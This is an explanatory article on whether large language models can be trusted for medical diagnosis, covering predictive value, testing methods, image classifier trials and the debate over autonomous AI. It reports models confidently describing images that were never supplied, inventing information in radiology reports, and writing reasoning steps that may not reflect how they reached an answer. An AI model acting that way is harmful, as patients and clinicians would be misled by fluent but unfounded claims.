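# Large language models in medical diagnosis: when to trust them and what evidence would justify clinical use

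## What a diagnosis is and how a language model produces one

Medical diagnosis is the process of working out which disease or condition explains a person's health problem. Clinicians have traditionally done this using the patient's account, a physical examination and, increasingly, laboratory tests and scans. Since the early 2020s, people have also asked large language models diagnostic questions. These models are computer systems that learn from text, and often from images, and answer by generating text piece by piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. A language model can name a likely disease from a description of a patient within seconds, but naming the disease is only one part of diagnosis, and judging the model's answer requires some understanding of the other parts.

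### From symptoms to a diagnosis

A clinician begins by gathering findings from the patient's account, the examination and the medical records. The clinician then forms a differential diagnosis, which is a ranked list of conditions that could explain the findings, chooses tests to distinguish between these conditions, and reorders the list based on the results. Treatment also provides evidence, since a patient who does not improve on the usual drug for the suspected disease may not have that disease.

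*The Economics of Diagnostic Safety* (Slawomirski, Kelly and colleagues, 2025), an OECD working paper, describes diagnosis as a Bayesian process, in which each new piece of evidence changes the probability of each candidate diagnosis. On this view, an early guess that turns out wrong is not in itself an error, because it can help narrow the possibilities. More testing does not always help, because at some point the next test costs more than it is worth.

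Clinicians weigh urgency as well as probability. Zwaan and Singh (2015), in *The challenges in defining and measuring diagnostic error*, describe a panel of experts who disagreed about the care of a 48-year-old woman who came to an emergency room with abdominal pain. Her physician considered a bowel obstruction and, after discussing it with her, tried constipation medicine before a CT scan, which would have exposed her to radiation and contrast dye. The medicine failed, and the next day a scan showed an obstruction that required surgery. Most of the panel would have called this a delayed diagnosis if the obstruction had looked likely on the first day. If it had looked very unlikely, waiting may have been good practice. The same decision and outcome can therefore count as an error or not, depending on how likely the obstruction looked at the time, which reviewers have to reconstruct afterwards.

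Testing a language model's diagnoses requires a right answer to compare them with. Researchers call the best available determination of what the patient had the reference standard. It may be a biopsy, an autopsy, months of follow-up or the vote of an expert panel, and it is often less reliable than the name suggests. One reason is that diseases change. In an example from Zwaan and Singh, a doctor diagnoses influenza in a patient with a cough and a temperature of 37.9°C, and two days later another doctor finds pneumonia on an X-ray. The first doctor may have missed the pneumonia, or it may not have developed yet. Some conditions also lack an agreed classification; Slawomirski and colleagues name sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) and irritable bowel syndrome. Finally, reviewers who know how a case ended tend to overestimate how predictable the outcome was.

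Most tests of language models use vignettes, which are written patient cases. The writer usually already knows the diagnosis and chooses which findings to include. This makes vignettes easy to score but rather different from seeing patients in a clinic.

### What an alarm is worth

Sensitivity and specificity measure how well a test separates people who have a condition from people who don't. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition who test positive, and specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Neither is the probability that a patient who tests positive has the condition.

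Suppose that 1,000 people come in with a headache and that 10 of them have a bleed in the brain. A test with 95% sensitivity and 90% specificity would, on average, sort them like this:

| | Bleed (10 people) | No bleed (990 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Test raises an alarm | 9.5 | 99 |
| Test gives the all-clear | 0.5 | 891 |

Of 108.5 alarms, 9.5 are right. The share of alarms that are right is the positive predictive value, and here it is just under 9%. The general formula needs one more quantity, the prevalence, meaning the share of the tested people who have the condition:

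positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

An all-clear from the same test is very informative, since only about one in 1,800 of the people it clears has a bleed. If a specialist unit uses the test on 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have a bleed, the test raises 190 true alarms and 80 false ones, so about 70% of its alarms are right. A tool with good results in a hospital could therefore produce mostly false alarms among the general public, where the condition is rarer.

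This calculation is an example of Bayesian updating. Before the test, the odds of a bleed are 10 to 990. A positive result multiplies them by 9.5 (95% divided by 10%), which gives the 9% probability above. A second positive result, from an equally good test whose errors are independent of the first test's, would raise the probability to about 48%, and nobody would send a patient with that risk home without a scan.

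Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, use the same 95% and 90% for an imaginary pneumonia detector and argue that a clinician cannot determine from such figures whether a particular patient's alarm is true or false. They accept that a model can give a probability for an individual, but object that clinical decisions often demand certainty. Hardly any test provides that certainty, though, and clinicians routinely act on probabilities. The paper's example also omits the prevalence of pneumonia, which a clinician would need to calculate the probability that a patient has it.

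Language models usually produce a list or a paragraph, so a researcher has to decide what counts as a positive result. If a brain bleed listed fifth counts, sensitivity goes up and specificity goes down.

### How a language model generates an answer

A language model is a network of many billions of adjustable numbers, which developers train in stages. They start with an enormous collection of text, which software cuts into tokens (words or fragments of words). In the first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training software then adjusts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After trillions of such corrections, the model can continue almost any kind of text, including case reports and textbook chapters. This training favours likely text, so it favours true text only as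 far as true text is also likely.

A second stage of training turns this model from one that continues text into one that answers questions. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. People or other models then rate its attempts, and developers adjust it towards the attempts that score well. For problems with checkable solutions, such as those in mathematics, a program can do the rating.

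A language model's input includes the user's question, the conversation so far and usually some instructions from the company that runs the product. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and the software picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. To use invented figures, after the words "the most likely diagnosis is", a model might give "migraine" 60%, "tension" 25% and "subarachnoid" (the start of a name for one kind of brain bleed) 5%, with the rest spread over other words. These are probabilities of words, and they need not match the patient's chances of having each disease. Calibration is a separate property that researchers have to measure. It is how well a model's stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are right.

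This explains most of the variation between answers. Software commonly picks the next token at random, weighted by probability, so with the figures above one run in twenty would begin to name a brain bleed, and the rest of the answer would build on that. The probabilities also depend on the wording of the question and on earlier messages in the conversation. Companies also update the model behind a product, sometimes without users noticing. Even with the random draw switched off, tiny numerical differences between computers can occasionally change which token is picked when two are almost equally probable.

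In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on patient vignettes. They ran the same prompt three times in separate sessions and had physicians grade every run. They suggest that sensitivity to wording may explain why the model did better with their carefully developed prompt than when practising physicians used it.

Many current language models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Each token becomes input for the next, so a model that has first listed the candidate diagnoses can then check each one against the findings. This tends to help with problems that have several parts. However, the written steps may be a poor record of what produced the answer, because a model can write a justification for a conclusion it would have reached anyway.

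Retrieval is a search step in which software looks for relevant documents, such as a treatment guideline or the patient's old records, and pastes passages from them into the model's input. The answer can then draw on facts newer than the training data, and a reader can check the sources. Retrieval does not help if the search finds the wrong passage or the model misreads the right one.

Models that accept images convert each image into numbers and process them alongside the text, so a user can upload a scan and ask about it. Toma and Yusupov describe an experiment in which five such models from 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, interpreted the same CT scan of a head. One mistook a stroke from a blocked vessel for a bleed and placed it on the wrong side of the brain. This mistake is dangerous because clot-dissolving drugs can save a patient with a blockage but kill one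 with a bleed. When each model then graded all five answers, one read the scan as showing fresh damage with swelling, and another as showing old damage with shrinkage. One scan cannot give an error rate, but it shows that fluent text about an image is not evidence that the model read the image correctly.

Toma and Yusupov conclude that language models approximate a differential diagnosis without understanding the underlying disease. That may be true, but we can't judge how good the answers are from the mechanism alone. A model that predicts the last paragraph of a case report well must have learned a good deal about which findings go with which diseases, though how much it has learned has to be tested.

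### How often clinicians are wrong

A language model that makes mistakes could still improve on the diagnoses patients get now, so the human error rate matters, but nobody knows it precisely. Slawomirski and colleagues put it at up to 15% of diagnoses, depending on the setting. *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (Newman-Toker, 2025) gives lower figures: 5.2% in emergency departments, 6.3% in primary care and 7.2% among general medical inpatients. The inpatient figure comes from a Boston hospital where clinicians reviewed the charts of 675 admissions, and it includes only errors that caused harm.

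The results of chart review depend heavily on the reviewers. In *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026), two internists reviewed the records of 347 patients in Swiss hospitals. They independently agreed on a diagnostic error in only 18 patients. The final count was 52 patients with at least one error, or 15%, and most of the others were added after discussion with senior colleagues.

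Charts also omit information. Newman-Toker cites two studies of emergency care at the same hospitals. The one that followed patients over time by telephone found 18 times as many harmful diagnostic events as the one that looked back through selected charts. The definition of an error can change the result almost as much. In cancer research, more than half of diagnoses may count as errors if a short delay qualifies, but fewer than 10% may count if only a long delay does.

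Lin, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home*, used insurance claims from older Americans rather than charts. Of 302,837 hospital admissions for ten dangerous conditions, 4.5% involved patients whom an emergency department had sent home in the previous nine days. Some of those visits would have been unrelated to the later illness, so the researchers subtracted the rate of such visits among comparable people, which left 3.2%. Rates ranged from 2.1% for spontaneous bleeding in the brain to 15.6% for spinal abscess. The researchers contrast their result with a US government agency's report that more than 7.4 million emergency patients may be misdiagnosed, a figure they say rests on four small studies from outside the US.

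Their claims-based method cannot confirm that anyone made a mistake, and it misses errors that never led to an admission. For spinal abscess, *Challenges and Solutions in Applying Large Language Models to Guideline-Based Management Planning* (2025) repeats a miss rate of 62.1%, four times the figure from the claims. The nine-day window probably explains part of the gap, because doctors can miss an abscess for weeks.

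*Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA* (Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues, 2023) estimates that misdiagnosis kills or permanently disables 795,000 Americans a year. For 15 diseases, the researchers multiplied the number of new cases by the share that clinicians miss or diagnose late, and by the share of those errors that end in serious harm. They then scaled the total up to cover other diseases. *How safe is the diagnostic process in healthcare?* (Marang-van de Mheen, Thomas and Graber, 2023) traces the harm share to five studies with 374 serious harms among 1,216 errors. Two of the five were surveys that asked physicians to recall an error, and people are more likely to remember errors that did serious harm. Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues favour a stricter version of the calculation, which gives about half a million a year, and they still consider that a very large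 problem.

None of these rates is comparable to a language model's score on a set of vignettes. A 6% error rate in primary care is an average over many visits, including easy ones, while a model's 20% error rate might come from deliberately difficult cases. A fair comparison gives clinicians and the model the same cases and information, and scores both against the same reference standard.

### Who acts on the answer

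Whether using a given model is reasonable or reckless depends on the task and, in large part, on who checks its answer before it reaches the patient.

A patient who asks a chatbot for a diagnosis must decide alone which symptoms to mention, often without knowing which ones matter, and then judge the reply. Someone with a sudden, severe headache who types only "bad headache, tired" has left out the sudden onset, which would have made a brain bleed a possible diagnosis.

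A clinician who consults a tool brings findings from an examination and can reject the tool's answer. Physicians worked this way in the trial by Goh and colleagues, where half of them had GPT-4 alongside their usual reference works. Graders gave points for plausible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, and sensible next steps. This use should be judged by how well the clinician and the tool perform together, which can differ a good deal from how well the tool performs alone.

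A system can also act without a clinician's review. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites a trial in 900 people with diabetes in which software detected eye damage with 87.2% sensitivity and 90.7% specificity, and no specialist checked its readings at the time. That software was an image classifier, a model that labels one kind of medical image from a fixed set of options. A language model used this way could make a far wider range of errors.

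The 99 false alarms from the headache example affect different people in each case. A chatbot frightens 99 people, some of whom go to an emergency department. If a clinician reviews the output first, many of the false alarms may take only a few minutes' thought, while an autonomous system might book 99 scans. These distinctions can blur in practice, because a doctor who approves a hundred outputs a day without reading them is only nominally supervising the system.

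## How language models differ from image classifiers

Much of the strongest evidence for AI in diagnosis comes from image classifiers, like the retinal software in the diabetes trial above. Their narrow scope makes them much easier to test than language models, which are useful for far more tasks.

### From an image to a score

Transpara, a commercial program for reading mammograms (breast X-rays), is a typical classifier. *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* describes how version 1.5.0 works. The program first evens out the brightness of the images, because scanners from different manufacturers produce slightly different pictures. Neural networks then search for calcifications (small calcium deposits that can be a sign of cancer) and soft-tissue lesions. The program combines the results and gives each suspicious region a score from 1 to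 100. It marks any region that scores above a threshold, 60 by default, and scores the whole examination from 1 to 10 based on the most suspicious region.

Networks like these learn from many labelled images. Training adjusts the network until images labelled "cancer" tend to get high scores and the rest low ones.

The threshold sets the balance between missed cases and false alarms. In *Using deep learning to assist readers during the arbitration process*, researchers ran a classifier on 2,257 mammography examinations that had led human readers to recall the women for more tests. The software scored each abnormality from 0 to 95. A threshold of 1 would have spared about 600 of the women an unnecessary recall, but sensitivity would have dropped from 96.7% to 91.1%, or about 17 more missed cancers out of 305. A higher threshold would spare more women but miss more cancers. The best balance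 depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm, which the software cannot determine.

To compare classifiers without choosing a threshold, researchers often use the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen image with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The AUC measures only how well a classifier ranks images, so a classifier with an excellent AUC can still perform badly at a poorly chosen threshold.

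### How a language model compares

| | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Input | One kind of image | Any text, often with images |
| Output | A score or one of a few labels | Any text |
| Threshold | A number that someone can adjust | None built in |
| Repeatability | Same image and version, same score | Answers can vary between runs |
| User's wording | No effect | Can change the answer |
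| Updates | The maker can freeze a version | The model's owner may change it at any time |

If a classifier raises too many alarms, a hospital can move the threshold and calculate the effect from past cases. The closest equivalent with a language model is to tell it to be more cautious or ask it for a probability, and someone then has to measure the effect of that instruction. A developer could restore the threshold by asking the model the same yes-or-no question about every patient and turning the answers into a score, but this means using the language model as a classifier.

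Users can't always reduce the random variation between a model's answers. *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability* (2026) tested 34 language models on radiology questions, using the least random settings each company offered. Users can't change these settings on OpenAI's reasoning models, such as o3, so the researchers used the defaults.

Control over updates matters because a test result applies only to the version that researchers tested. In the trial of the retinal software, an outside company kept the program locked so its maker could not alter it. The maker later adapted the software to a cheaper handheld camera, and *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system* describes the new study that followed at eight clinics in 2023. Many language-model products instead depend on another company's foundation model,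 which is a general-purpose model. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) counts limited visibility into such models among the risks of these products. A company can avoid part of this problem by running a fixed copy of an open model on its own computers.

### Why one sample is not enough

A classifier with one kind of input and a yes-or-no output has just two error rates, its misses and its false alarms. A single representative sample can estimate both, and the uncertainty is easy to calculate:

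standard error = √[p × (1 − p) ÷ n]

Here p is the measured rate and n is the number of people it was measured on. In the retinal trial, 198 people had the disease and the measured sensitivity was 87.2%, so the standard error was 2.4 percentage points. The true sensitivity is probably within about five points of the measured one, as long as future patients and photographs resemble those in the trial.

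To test a language model on 1,000 diseases with the same precision, a hospital would need about 200 confirmed cases of each, or 200,000 in all. Some of the diseases are so rare that it would never find that many cases. Even if it did, it would have tested only one way of describing each patient. In an August 2026 discussion paper, which Eglovitch quotes, the FDA concedes that the range of inputs and outputs may be "too large for such testing to be practical".

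Researchers can still estimate how often the model is wrong from a random sample of real conversations. This is worth doing, but the overall error rate is a poor measure of how the model handles rare emergencies. A thousand conversations about headaches might include only a handful of brain bleeds, and a model that missed all of them could still have an error rate below 1%.

A hospital can also narrow its use of a language model enough for ordinary testing to work, for example by giving a frozen version of the model one type of document, one fixed question and a short list of permitted answers. This gives up much of the flexibility that makes language models attractive, but it may be worthwhile for many hospital tasks.

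### What good evidence for a classifier looks like

Diabetes can damage the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, and early treatment can prevent much of the resulting blindness. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested IDx-DR, software that looks for this damage. At ten primary care clinics in 2017, staff who had never photographed an eye took the pictures after four hours of training. The software checked the pictures' quality, searched them for particular signs of damage such as small haemorrhages, and reported only whether the patient had more than mild disease. Expert photographers then took wider, three-dimensional photographs and a retinal scan of the same patients. Specialists at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded these without seeing the software's answers, and their grades were the reference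 standard.

The software correctly identified 173 of 198 people with the disease and 556 of 621 without it. The published specificity of 90.7% is slightly higher than those counts give because the researchers corrected for having recruited extra high-risk patients. Another 40 people had no complete reference grading. If the software had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, still above the 75% that the researchers had set out to exceed. IDx, which makes the software, funded the study but had little room to influence the result because the software was locked and the grading was independent.

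An almost identical version had reached 97% sensitivity in the laboratory, ten percentage points higher. In that test, experts set the reference standard using the same photographs the software received, so disease visible only in wider or three-dimensional images did not count as a miss. A test on selected images can overstate a language model's accuracy in the same way.

*Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) reports three similar prospective studies of a newer system, AEYE-DS, with more than 1,200 patients in total. Most of the researchers work for the system's maker. The software is "autonomous" only in deciding who should see a specialist. It does not make the final diagnosis, as *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* explains.

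These studies measure accuracy, but accurate software does not necessarily improve care. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, went further with a randomised trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers assigned 105,934 women to either this standard double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software determined whether one or two radiologists read each examination and helped them find suspicious regions.

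Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. AI also cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%, according to earlier results from the trial summarised in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*.

Finding more cancers at screening is not always a benefit, because some grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm. The trial's main outcome was therefore the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening missed and that came to light before the next round or within two years of the last one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. This 12% difference was not statistically significant, as the plausible range ran from 35% fewer to 18% more. The researchers designed the trial to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it narrowly did so.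 This is good evidence that Swedish radiologists can use the software to find more cancers with less work. It isn't yet evidence that fewer women die, and it doesn't show how the software would perform without radiologists.

### How classifiers fail despite their narrow scope

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two systems, but only 0.815 on X-rays from a third system, in Indiana.

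The likely reason is that 34.2% of the X-rays from one of the training hospitals showed pneumonia, compared with 1.2% from the other. A rule that ranked X-rays only by hospital, without using the image, achieved an AUC of 0.861. The researchers also trained a network to recognise the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time for these two hospitals. To check the explanation, they built training sets in which pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. The network's results improved on X-rays from those hospitals but not on X-rays from Indiana.

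DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that classifiers relied on features unrelated to the lungs. They copied the method of several published COVID-19 detectors, taking images of infected patients from one source and images of uninfected patients from another. The classifiers lost half of their predictive performance on outside data. The researchers then edited the X-rays by hand. Swapping the marker that labels the left or right side of the body changed the predicted odds of COVID-19, as did moving the collarbones to the top of the image.

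Testing at another hospital is the usual defence against this problem, but DeGrave and colleagues show that it can fail. In both of their datasets, technicians positioned infected patients differently from uninfected ones, so a classifier that used positioning would still have gained some accuracy from it on the outside data.

A classifier can also flag too many images even when it still ranks them well. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested version 1.2 of Google's mammography classifier at 12 screening sites in London. They used shadow deployment, in which the software ran on live cases but clinicians could not see its output. The researchers had set the threshold using mammograms from 2016. On mammograms from 2023, the software would have recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service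 and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. Its AUC, which measures how well it ranks images, was still 0.98, the same as on the older images. After about two weeks the researchers changed the threshold, and the software's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

The fault was easy to find and partly easy to fix, because a classifier's recall rate is a single number that a clinic can check every week. If an update made a language model overstate risks, its reports might read only a little differently, and the clinic could miss the change.

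### Models that read images and write reports

Some language models accept an X-ray and write a radiology report about it. They take an image as input, like a classifier, but produce free text, like a chatbot. Their errors can therefore be of any kind, including references to earlier scans that nobody supplied.

*Comparative evaluation of generative AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared reports from five of these models with radiologists' original reports for 478 emergency patients at a hospital in Seoul. Three chest radiologists graded all six reports for each patient without knowing who or what had written them. The table shows the share of gradings in each category.

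| Author of the report | Unacceptable, clinically significant miss | Usable with minor edits at most | Invented information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 13.9% | 74.3% | 0.1% |
| AIRead | 5.3% | 84.5% | 0.3% |
| MedGemma | 16.8% | 71.4% | 5.4% |
| MAIRA-2 | 24.5% | 65.6% | 17.4% |
| MedVersa | 25.9% | 63.7% | 12.3% |
| Lingshu | 43.0% | 41.1% | 11.0% |

AIRead's reports clearly did better than the radiologists'. But the radiologists' reports came from a busy emergency department, where residents did much of the reading and the typical report was five words long. The company that makes AIRead is also one of the institutions behind the study. The most useful result is probably the difference between models. The worst made eight times as many serious misses as the best on the same X-rays, so nobody can assess the claim that "AI can write X-ray reports" without knowing which model it refers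 to.

The Australian company Harrison.ai makes a model that covers most plain X-rays as well as mammograms. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) says that, in the company's own tests, it was the only system to pass a simulated version of a British radiology examination. The report also cites an independent 2025 evaluation of the model's predecessor, in which reviewers considered 65.4% of the model's drafts clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of radiologists' reports. No regulator has cleared either version for clinical use.

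General-purpose models are improving quickly at difficult cases. In September 2025, the best of them diagnosed about 30% of the cases in Radiology's Last Exam, while radiologists diagnosed 83%. CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* reports that Gemini 3.0 Pro reached 51% two months later. A 2026 version of the exam, which tested 16 models on 200 cases, also deducts points for confident mistakes. According to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. On accuracy alone, Gemini 3 Pro came close to the radiologists.

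Scores like these may overstate how well a model reads the image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) asked models about images without attaching any. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and other leading models confidently described the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. When Gemini 3 Pro had to diagnose non-existent scans and photographs, its answers were biased towards disease and often included heart attacks and skin cancer. A patient whose image failed to upload could therefore receive an alarming diagnosis.

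The researchers then removed the images from six standard tests, three of them medical, and four leading models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. They also trained a small text-only model on the questions from a large chest X-ray test. It beat all the leading models on new questions from that test, and it beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points on average. The questions evidently contained clues to their answers, which served as a shortcut like the hospital markers, but in the text. GPT-5.1 did worse when the researchers told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess.

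*ABRA* (2026) tested language models operating radiology viewing software, and measured their ability to read images separately from their ability to do the rest of a radiologist's computer work. When given the findings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 1.00 out of 1 for marking them correctly and GPT-5.4 scored 0.98. When the models had to find the abnormalities themselves, those scores fell to 0.02 and 0.03, and the best of the ten models, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 0.25.

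### What a classifier's record says about a language model

The Swedish result comes from one program, used in a particular way by Swedish radiologists, and does not automatically apply to another mammography classifier. Kelly and colleagues found that even the same classifier recalled 10.9% of women whose images came from a newer scanner, against 6.3% with an older model from the same manufacturer. The 80.5% figure is not evidence for a chatbot that accepts mammograms. Neither is the FDA's authorisation of many AI devices, most of which are narrow programs for radiology.

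The methods of these studies can still be used to test language models. Abràmoff and colleagues froze the software, recruited ordinary patients and had independent experts set the reference standard. Gommers and colleagues randomised women and counted the cancers that screening missed. A company can do all of this with a language model if it first decides what the model is for. The failures of image classifiers are also a warning, because language models too learn from whatever patterns their training data contain, and they have far more possible shortcuts to learn.

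A language model that can comment on anything in a photograph might notice conditions that a classifier wasn't built to detect. In its trial, IDx-DR failed to flag 6 of the 11 people who had an enlarged optic cup, a possible sign of glaucoma, because it wasn't designed to look for glaucoma. A language model might have mentioned the enlarged cup, but it might also have reported glaucoma in dozens of healthy eyes. Only a test on similar patients would show whether it would do either.

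## The case for and against reliance, and why it depends on the use

Their breadth makes language models hard to test, but it is also the main reason to use them. Toma and Yusupov estimate that covering all of diagnosis would take 50,000 to 150,000 single-purpose programs, with a separate one for each subtype, level of severity and kind of patient. The devices that regulators have cleared so far cover less than 1% of that. Toma and Yusupov see this as a reason to give up on complete coverage and build tools that predict how an illness will develop. An enthusiast could argue for language models instead, since a single model can already comment on nearly all of those conditions. Physicians disagree sharply about whether anyone should rely on its output.

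### The case for reliance

The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians both hold that AI should assist physicians, not replace them. Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues (2026) reject this view in their JAMA essay *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* They think AI working alone will probably soon do better than physicians at five basic mental tasks of medicine, and that it will be ready for some real workflows by 2030. They also argue that a supervising physician is likely to make such a system worse.

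A physician who supervises a model improves accuracy only by correcting more errors than he or she adds. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right and a physician overrules it in ten. If seven of those ten answers were right, the physician has introduced seven errors, and even correcting the other three leaves only 86 cases right.

The argument holds only if the model alone is "consistently superior" to physicians alone, a condition Medical Economics quotes from the essay. It also treats all errors as equally serious. If the physician's seven errors were unnecessary blood tests and the three corrections were missed heart attacks, the supervision was well worth having. Two of the essay's four writers have commercial interests in the field. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* reports that Vinod Khosla is a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla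 runs a health technology company.

The physician Sumant Ranji, replying to the essay in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, objects that many of the studies behind such claims score individual tasks, such as choosing a test, and often use simulated patients. Hospitals have spent decades improving measurable steps of care, but patients have not always done better as a result. Ranji cites a trial in Kenyan clinics in which a language model improved the written diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures.

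Robert Wachter, who chairs the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, argues more modestly that AI does not have to be perfect, only better than a system that is already failing patients, as summarised by KFF's *The Business of Health with Chip Kahn*. He expects the best care to come from physicians who use AI, and care from AI alone to be medicine's "economy class". The title of a Tradeoffs interview with him, *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), suggests that cost is part of his argument.

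Clinicians' own errors support Wachter's case. In addition to the error rates from charts and insurance claims, autopsy studies suggest that misdiagnosis contributes to perhaps one in ten American deaths, according to Harvard Medical School's *If AI Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors*. That figure may be too high, because hospitals perform few autopsies and are more likely to perform them in puzzling cases. More importantly, clinicians' errors favour a model only if it gets those same cases right, and a model trained on what clinicians wrote may have learned some of their mistakes.

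Another argument for reliance is access. The New York Times' *A.I. Is Making Doctors Answer a Question* (2026) describes a service for people with acid reflux, who used to wait as long as six months for an appointment. They now get information right away, and a doctor sees those who have warning signs or do not improve with treatment. A small minority feel that they are getting second-rate care. The argument works here because the service leads to treatment and, for those who need one, a doctor. It would be much weaker for a chatbot that diagnosed pneumonia in someone who could not get antibiotics. Similarly, a model that costs almost nothing per answer can still be expensive if its answers send many healthy people to emergency departments.

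### The case against reliance

John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, insists that physicians have to stay involved. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), he asks whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them in an emergency room. Most people probably wouldn't, but the question assumes that a physician is available, and there are better arguments for his position.

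One argument against reliance is that a language model's errors are hard to notice. The physician Dhruv Khullar watched an AI present a case in a demonstration and found it hard to distinguish from many of the doctors he had heard in medical training. A senior doctor can usually hear when a trainee is unsure, but a language model's wrong answers can be as fluent as its right ones. In Tradeoffs' *Should I Trust AI to Diagnose Me* (2025), Khullar recommends using AI as a guide and says he often consults it only after reaching a diagnosis, to check for anything he missed. This is sensible advice for a doctor, but most patients have no diagnosis of their own to start from.

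A language model also can't press on a painful abdomen, so it depends on someone else to do so and describe the result. Stier (2026) warns in *Lost in digitalization* that remote care can collect more measurements than ever while missing what the illness is like for the patient, though this is not an empirical finding. How much the missing examination matters depends on the task. It is a serious problem when a patient has abdominal pain at home, but hardly one when the model is giving a second reading of a scan.

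Toma and Yusupov worry that if software takes over the routine cases, doctors will be left with the hardest ones and lose the practice that prepared them for those. Emanuel and colleagues also expect doctors to lose skills, but see this as another reason to let the software work alone. They disagree about whether software will become good enough at unusual cases before doctors get worse at them.

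Finally, it may be unclear who is responsible for a mistake. In Health Populi's *Dr. Wachter Bets on A Giant Leap for AI in Health Care* (2026), Wachter recounts the legal scholar Michelle Mello asking whether it is fair that a patient will sue the supervising physician when a system fails after being right the last 20 times. Twenty correct answers in a row are weaker evidence of reliability than they seem, since a system that is wrong one time in 20 has a 36% chance of producing them. Responsibility is even less settled without a supervising physician, because liability rules assume that there is one, as epocrates notes. But lawmakers could assign responsibility to the company or the hospital, so this is an objection to current liability rules more than to the technology.

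### Answers without reasons

Nobody can look through the billions of numbers in a language model and see why it named one disease and not another. Some philosophers think this alone should rule out relying on the model. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* argues that proper care includes being able to explain a diagnosis to the patient. On this view, a physician who passes on an unexplained output gives less effective care and shows less respect for the patient's dignity.

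Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus or trend towards one. Luciano Floridi, the leading supporter of a duty to explain, wants to make explainability a fifth principle of medical ethics for AI, alongside autonomy, doing good, avoiding harm and justice. Alex John London, the leading opponent, argues that accuracy matters more.

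London points out that medicine often works without anyone knowing why. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for decades because it stabilises mood, although its mechanism is still uncertain. Treatments based on convincing explanations, however, have sometimes done great harm. Surgeons long removed as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer, on the theory that this would prevent the cancer from returning, until trials showed that the theory was false. London concludes that choosing an explainable tool puts patients at risk if tests show that an opaque one is more accurate.

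Critics reply that a drug's effects carry over from a trial to ordinary care better than a model's accuracy does. In one example, a model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many of the photographs unusable. Blackman and Veerapen answer that when a model's accuracy doesn't carry over, this reflects the quality of the algorithm and its training data. They argue that openness about how developers built the model can reveal that weakness, while an explanation of a particular output can sound rational and still be wrong. In the Thai case, a trial run at the hospital would have exposed the problem whether or not the model was explainable.

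Stier objects that a drug stays the same, while some AI systems keep changing after approval. Even a frozen system may search databases whose contents change. This is a good reason to distrust a test of last year's version, but it is not an objection to opacity, because a fully transparent model would also need a new test after an update.

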